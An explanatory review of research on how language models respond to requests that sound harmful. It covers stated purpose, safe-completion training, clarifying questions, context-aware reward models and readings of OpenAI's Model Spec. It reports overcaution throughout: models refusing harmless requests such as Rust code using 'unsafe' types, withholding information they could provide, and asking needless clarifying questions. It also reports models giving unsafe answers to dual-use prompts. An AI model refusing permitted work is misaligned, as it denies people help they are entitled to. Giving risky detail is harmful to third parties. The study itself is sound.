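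In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a stated purpose changes models' answers. They took 398 requests that sound harmful, such as how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and gave each a harmless purpose, such as marketing coursework. They then scored 14 models against a checklist of the harmless information someone with that purpose would need. Given only the request, the models covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist. When the prompt also included the purpose, they covered between 25% and 72%, so they had been leaving out information they could provide. GPT-5.4's coverage doubled from 31.4% to 63.2%, while the harmfulness of its answers rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 on a five-point scale.

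In longer conversations, where a simulated user explained the purpose later, 13 of the 14 models covered more than when they knew the purpose from the start. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the accumulated context, but an item counts if the model covers it in any turn, so extra turns also raise the score. Coverage rose by 5 to 20 points even when the user only objected or repeated the request. The loss of safety varied by model. From the first reply to the worst reply in a conversation with explanations, harmfulness rose from 1.5 to 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.5 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next, where 4 counts as harmful.

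The researchers knew that every purpose was harmless, but an assistant can't check a user's purpose. A thief can claim to own the car. The weight a stated purpose deserves depends on how likely people are to lie about it and how much harm a lie could do.

### Refusal training and its two errors

Refusal training treats each prompt as either safe or unsafe, and teaches a model to comply fully with safe prompts and refuse unsafe ones. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail, using o3, an OpenAI model trained this way. They asked it for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, and it supplied them in detail. They then asked for the same information in a prompt that began by asking how to light the charge, and o3 refused to help at all. Neither prompt gave a purpose. The model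 could therefore refuse a fireworks technician and give an attacker full details because of how each worded the request.

The training produces two kinds of error: refusing harmless requests and giving too much detail in response to risky ones. Refusals can depend on a single word. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for code that uses "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the programming language Rust. Several large models refused it, although smaller ones treated it as harmless. When developers move the line between safe and unsafe prompts, they usually reduce one kind of error and increase the other. For example, a rule against answering any virology question would stop some dangerous answers but also block harmless questions from students.

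### Training on the safety of the answer

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed judging the answer instead of the prompt. OpenAI used their two-stage method, safe-completion training, for GPT-5.

The supervised stage starts with a written safety policy for each category of request, such as privacy or illegal activity. A reasoning model receives a prompt and the policy, then chooses one of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance that omits operational detail, or a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. Another model removes unsafe responses. The model in training then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and responses from the prompt without the policy.

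Reinforcement learning follows, with this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a useful alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal. Invented scores for the pyrotechnic question show the effect:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
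| General guidance with a few risky details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Relevant safety standards and questions to ask the manufacturer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A reward for refusing correctly would have given the last response either full marks or none, depending on how someone had labelled the prompt. Here the third response earns the most whether a technician or an attacker is asking. The method therefore favours a response that would be acceptable for anyone who might plausibly have sent the prompt, without identifying who did, so a licensed technician will sometimes get less than they need.

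OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, the models differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. On dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher than o3's. Safety on these prompts also improved in the controlled comparison, with a small but statistically significant gain in helpfulness.

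In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. This gain is weak evidence that a model can tell users apart, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a response with safety information or alternatives 2 or 3. Helpfulness scores also cover only the responses judged safe, so the two models in each pair are compared on somewhat different sets of responses.

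Human reviewers provide a more independent check, since they didn't see OpenAI's policy. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, which included harmless, dual-use and malicious requests:

| | Safe responses | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

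The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties. The controlled pair is the better evidence for the method and shows a large gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety. Unsafe responses also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### The same task with a different purpose

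If ChatGPT users' malicious prompts tend to be blunter or more technical than their harmless ones, a model can do well on a test built from these prompts by reacting to style. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this shortcut in *OpenSafeIntent*. For each of 115 tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious prompt that matched in topic, detail and complexity, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt. Another model and four people checked them. Twenty models then answered the prompts, and an automated grader scored the answers.

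Uppaal and colleagues report both the share of answers that were safe and the share of tasks on which a model was safe for all three purposes. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B were about equal on the first measure, but GPT-5.4 was ahead on the second, which they interpret as more consistent behaviour. However, a model also scores higher on the second measure if its unsafe answers are concentrated in fewer tasks. If 20% of the answers for each purpose are unsafe, a model is safe on 80% of tasks when the unsafe answers all fall on the same tasks, but on only 40% when they never coincide. A model can therefore score higher on this measure without being any better at taking purpose into account.

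The results on dual-use prompts are more informative. The researchers also scored usefulness from 0 to 1, counting any unsafe answer as 0. GPT-5.4, which they describe as trained for safe completion, had the highest score on dual-use prompts, at 0.63, and the average was 0.48. They also sorted the answers by type:

| Response to a dual-use prompt | Share of responses | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
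| High-level answer to the original request | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

The few remaining responses were refusals. High-level answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones, so teaching models to omit operational detail may not make their answers safer. A fraudster can still learn which weakness to exploit from a general account of how a fraud works. It was safer to change the task, for example by explaining how to protect a car from thieves instead of summarising their methods.

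But the models may have given high-level answers specifically to the riskiest prompts, so the table doesn't show that a given answer would have been safer if the model had changed the task. The grader is also least reliable on dual-use prompts, where its harm ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, mostly in one direction. Individual people's ratings differed from one another by 0.56.

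Small changes in wording appeared to matter too. Models answered all five versions of a dual-use prompt safely 53% of the time, answered all five unsafely 21% of the time, and gave a mixture 25% of the time. Some of that mixture is probably due to chance. A model with a 90% chance of answering each version safely, whatever the wording, would give a mixture 41% of the time. Repeating the identical prompt would separate the effect of wording from chance, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did when they tested changes of viewpoint in moral dilemmas.

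Uppaal and colleagues then took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what kind of response would be appropriate. Sometimes the model recommended an unrestricted answer, so it had failed to detect the risk. At other times it recommended restrictions that its own answer had not followed. GPT-5.4's failures were more often of this second kind. Better prompt labels might help when a model fails to detect the risk, but they would help less when the model already detects it.

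### Asking the user

When a request is merely incomplete, an assistant can ask for the missing fact. If a user asks for "the operating loss" from a table that covers two years, the assistant can ask which year they mean, and the user has no reason to lie. A question is worth asking if the answer could change the response enough to justify the interruption. Suppose a wrong answer wastes ten minutes of the user's time and a question takes two. If the more likely year has a 60% chance of being right, guessing wastes four minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. At 90%, guessing wastes one minute on average, so it should answer without asking.

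*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) calls this strategic clarification and reports that models ask less often than people do when a question is ambiguous. Uncertainty scores don't reliably show when to ask, because they are often too low on underspecified questions. Training can also discourage questions if a judge rates only the next reply, because the judge then rates a question below an answer, as the language-model judge that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested did. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes an earlier remedy that simulates the rest of the conversation and rates a question by the accuracy of the final answer. It adds that clarifying questions are still rare in practice.

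Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model both when to ask and what to ask. Besides a reward for the final answer, the model got a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question. It lost 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one. A further reward measured how much the user's reply helped:

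gain = ln(probability of the right answer with the reply / probability without it)

A fixed copy of the model estimated these probabilities. If a reply raised the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain would be ln 4, or about 1.39, whereas a reply that added nothing would give a gain of zero. The researchers tested the model on questions about financial tables, and scored answers by their overlap with the words of the correct answer:

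| Method | Score | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Instructed to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Always asking a clarifying question was worse than never asking one, though the fixed wording of the questions may be part of the reason. Without special training, the model asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score without leading the model to ask any clarifying questions, so clarification accounts for only part of the difference between the first row and the last.

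The trained model still asks for clarification too often. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 questions it would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, and about three in five of its requests would be unnecessary. The simulated user, GPT-4o, always had a clear intent and never showed impatience. The bonus also depended on labelling each question as either ambiguous or clear, so this training doesn't teach a model about questions whose ambiguity is debatable.

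*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) suggests that an assistant can ask better questions without using more computation. In its study, people answered an assistant's questions about images. Training brought the results closer to the reference images and cut the assistant's output by about 1,400 tokens per round, because it used far fewer tokens on internal reasoning.

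Asking more often does not by itself improve results. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions on long office tasks, much more often than Claude. It succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the questions did harm. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a shared task seldom asked about ambiguous wording. In most of these cases the ambiguity seemed to be a deliberate way of keeping the conversation short.

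### Reward models that see the context

An assistant that asks good questions must also learn to use the answers, which requires a reward model that scores responses in context. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model's error on a pair of responses is at most the sum of its error when it knows the true context and the error it adds by assuming the wrong one. For example, a reward model that judges explanations for beginners perfectly may still prefer the worse explanation because it wrongly assumes the reader is an expert.

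To test the first part, they built a dataset in which every preference reverses with the context. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about nutrition is better for a nutrition class, and one about sales is better for a business competition. Without the context, no model can do better than chance. The context was either a one-sentence criterion or a description of the situation:

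| Model | No context | With a criterion | With a situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52% | 93% | 81% |
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| The same, fine-tuned on reversed pairs | 51% | 99% | 96% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, which the researchers designed to be easy to judge in context. Human checkers agreed with at least 95% of a sample. The large gain from fine-tuning supports the view that labels matter, provided each label applies to a request and its context together. If a model is trained on the same pair of essays with opposite labels in different contexts, it can lower its loss only by using the context.

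Models sometimes failed to follow even explicit instructions. When the researchers asked for examples of bad answers and said that poor responses should score highly, one reward model's scores still matched people's ordinary preferences 72% of the time, compared with 77% without the instruction.

Finding the context is harder. On real preferences from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1% when GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and the two responses. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 was also given the person's choice, but a context produced this way can reveal the answer. Past choices may be a more practical source of context. For five invented users, accuracy was 53% with no profile, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the true profile.

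More context can also make the relevant part harder to find. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave models profiles containing about 200 statements of a person's values and four style preferences. The best models chose the response that suited the person in less than 75% of cases. Given only the relevant statements, they were right more than 99% of the time, although the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just those statements. When values and style pointed to different responses, the models tended to follow style.

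Reward models that are given a person's earlier choices as examples may not use them as intended. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed the preferences in the examples. Few of the models' correct predictions changed, even though the examples had helped during training. One explanation is that the models relied on other clues, such as which questions the person had asked. A model that did this might learn that someone asks about cars without learning what kind of answer they want.

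### Written principles instead of labels

A developer can also write down what the context should change, and why. A label on the car-door question records only "answer" or "refuse", while a principle such as "help people with their own property, but don't make theft easier" also covers bicycles, safes and requests that no annotator has seen. When the wording of a rule doesn't fit a request, a model can still apply the stated reason.

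According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's old policy on illegal activity required a refusal if a prompt sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or closely resembled such a request. Under the GPT-5 policy, the decision depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model may now answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview of well-known ones, but not with a targeted guide. If the user states a harmful aim, the model should refuse even to give general information that the policy otherwise allows.

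OpenAI's wider statement of principles is the Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In an earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI reported that its models had become better at following the document but still had room to improve, and said it would keep revising the text. Anthropic also uses written principles, in a method called constitutional AI. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues explain that in such methods the principles directly shape the training signal.

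Training with principles still requires labels, because an annotator or a grading model has to score each response against them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that whoever does this has considerable discretion when principles are vague or conflict. According to *RewardAnything* (2025), traditional reward models also often adapt poorly to explicit principles that differ from the preferences they learned.

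### Different readings of the same document

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested how far the Model Spec settles difficult requests. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values, such as doing what a user asks and protecting a company's interests. Five OpenAI models answered samples of these requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the whole Model Spec and judged whether each answer complied with it.

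For 76% of a random sample of 1,000 requests, a majority of the graders passed all five answers. The document therefore seems to allow an acceptable answer to most of these requests, although the researchers designed them to be difficult. All five answers failed on 9.7% of the requests where the OpenAI models' answers differed most from one another, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. The researchers attribute many such failures to the document. Under one principle, models should assume the best intentions, but others restrict dangerous information, so for some dual-use requests any answer breaks one of them.

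The three graders often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged a problem in 48% and o3 in 36%, and the two agreed on 68%. If their judgements had been statistically unrelated, they would have agreed on about half. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers checked these disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 judged that the answer complied because it contained no false statements. Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. More information about the family wouldn't settle this, because the graders disagreed about whether an omission can be inaccurate. Adding a sentence to the Model Spec could settle it for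 graders, but its writers would first have to agree on what it should say.

No grader was consistently the strictest. When a user asked a model to turn a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into modern slang, the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal because an assistant may push back against a request that isn't in the user's interest. Claude objected that the user had the right to transform their own family's text.

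Training on the majority verdict of such graders would discard their disagreement. The rule for combining verdicts can greatly affect the results. Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five answers failed 9.7% of the time by majority verdict, but 49.4% of the time when one grader's objection was enough to fail an answer.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues suggest using the disagreements to find passages that need a clearer definition or another example. Unanimous approval can also hide a gap. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model declined, but only some suggested safer forms of protection. The graders passed all the answers, so a reward based only on compliance would not favour the more useful ones.
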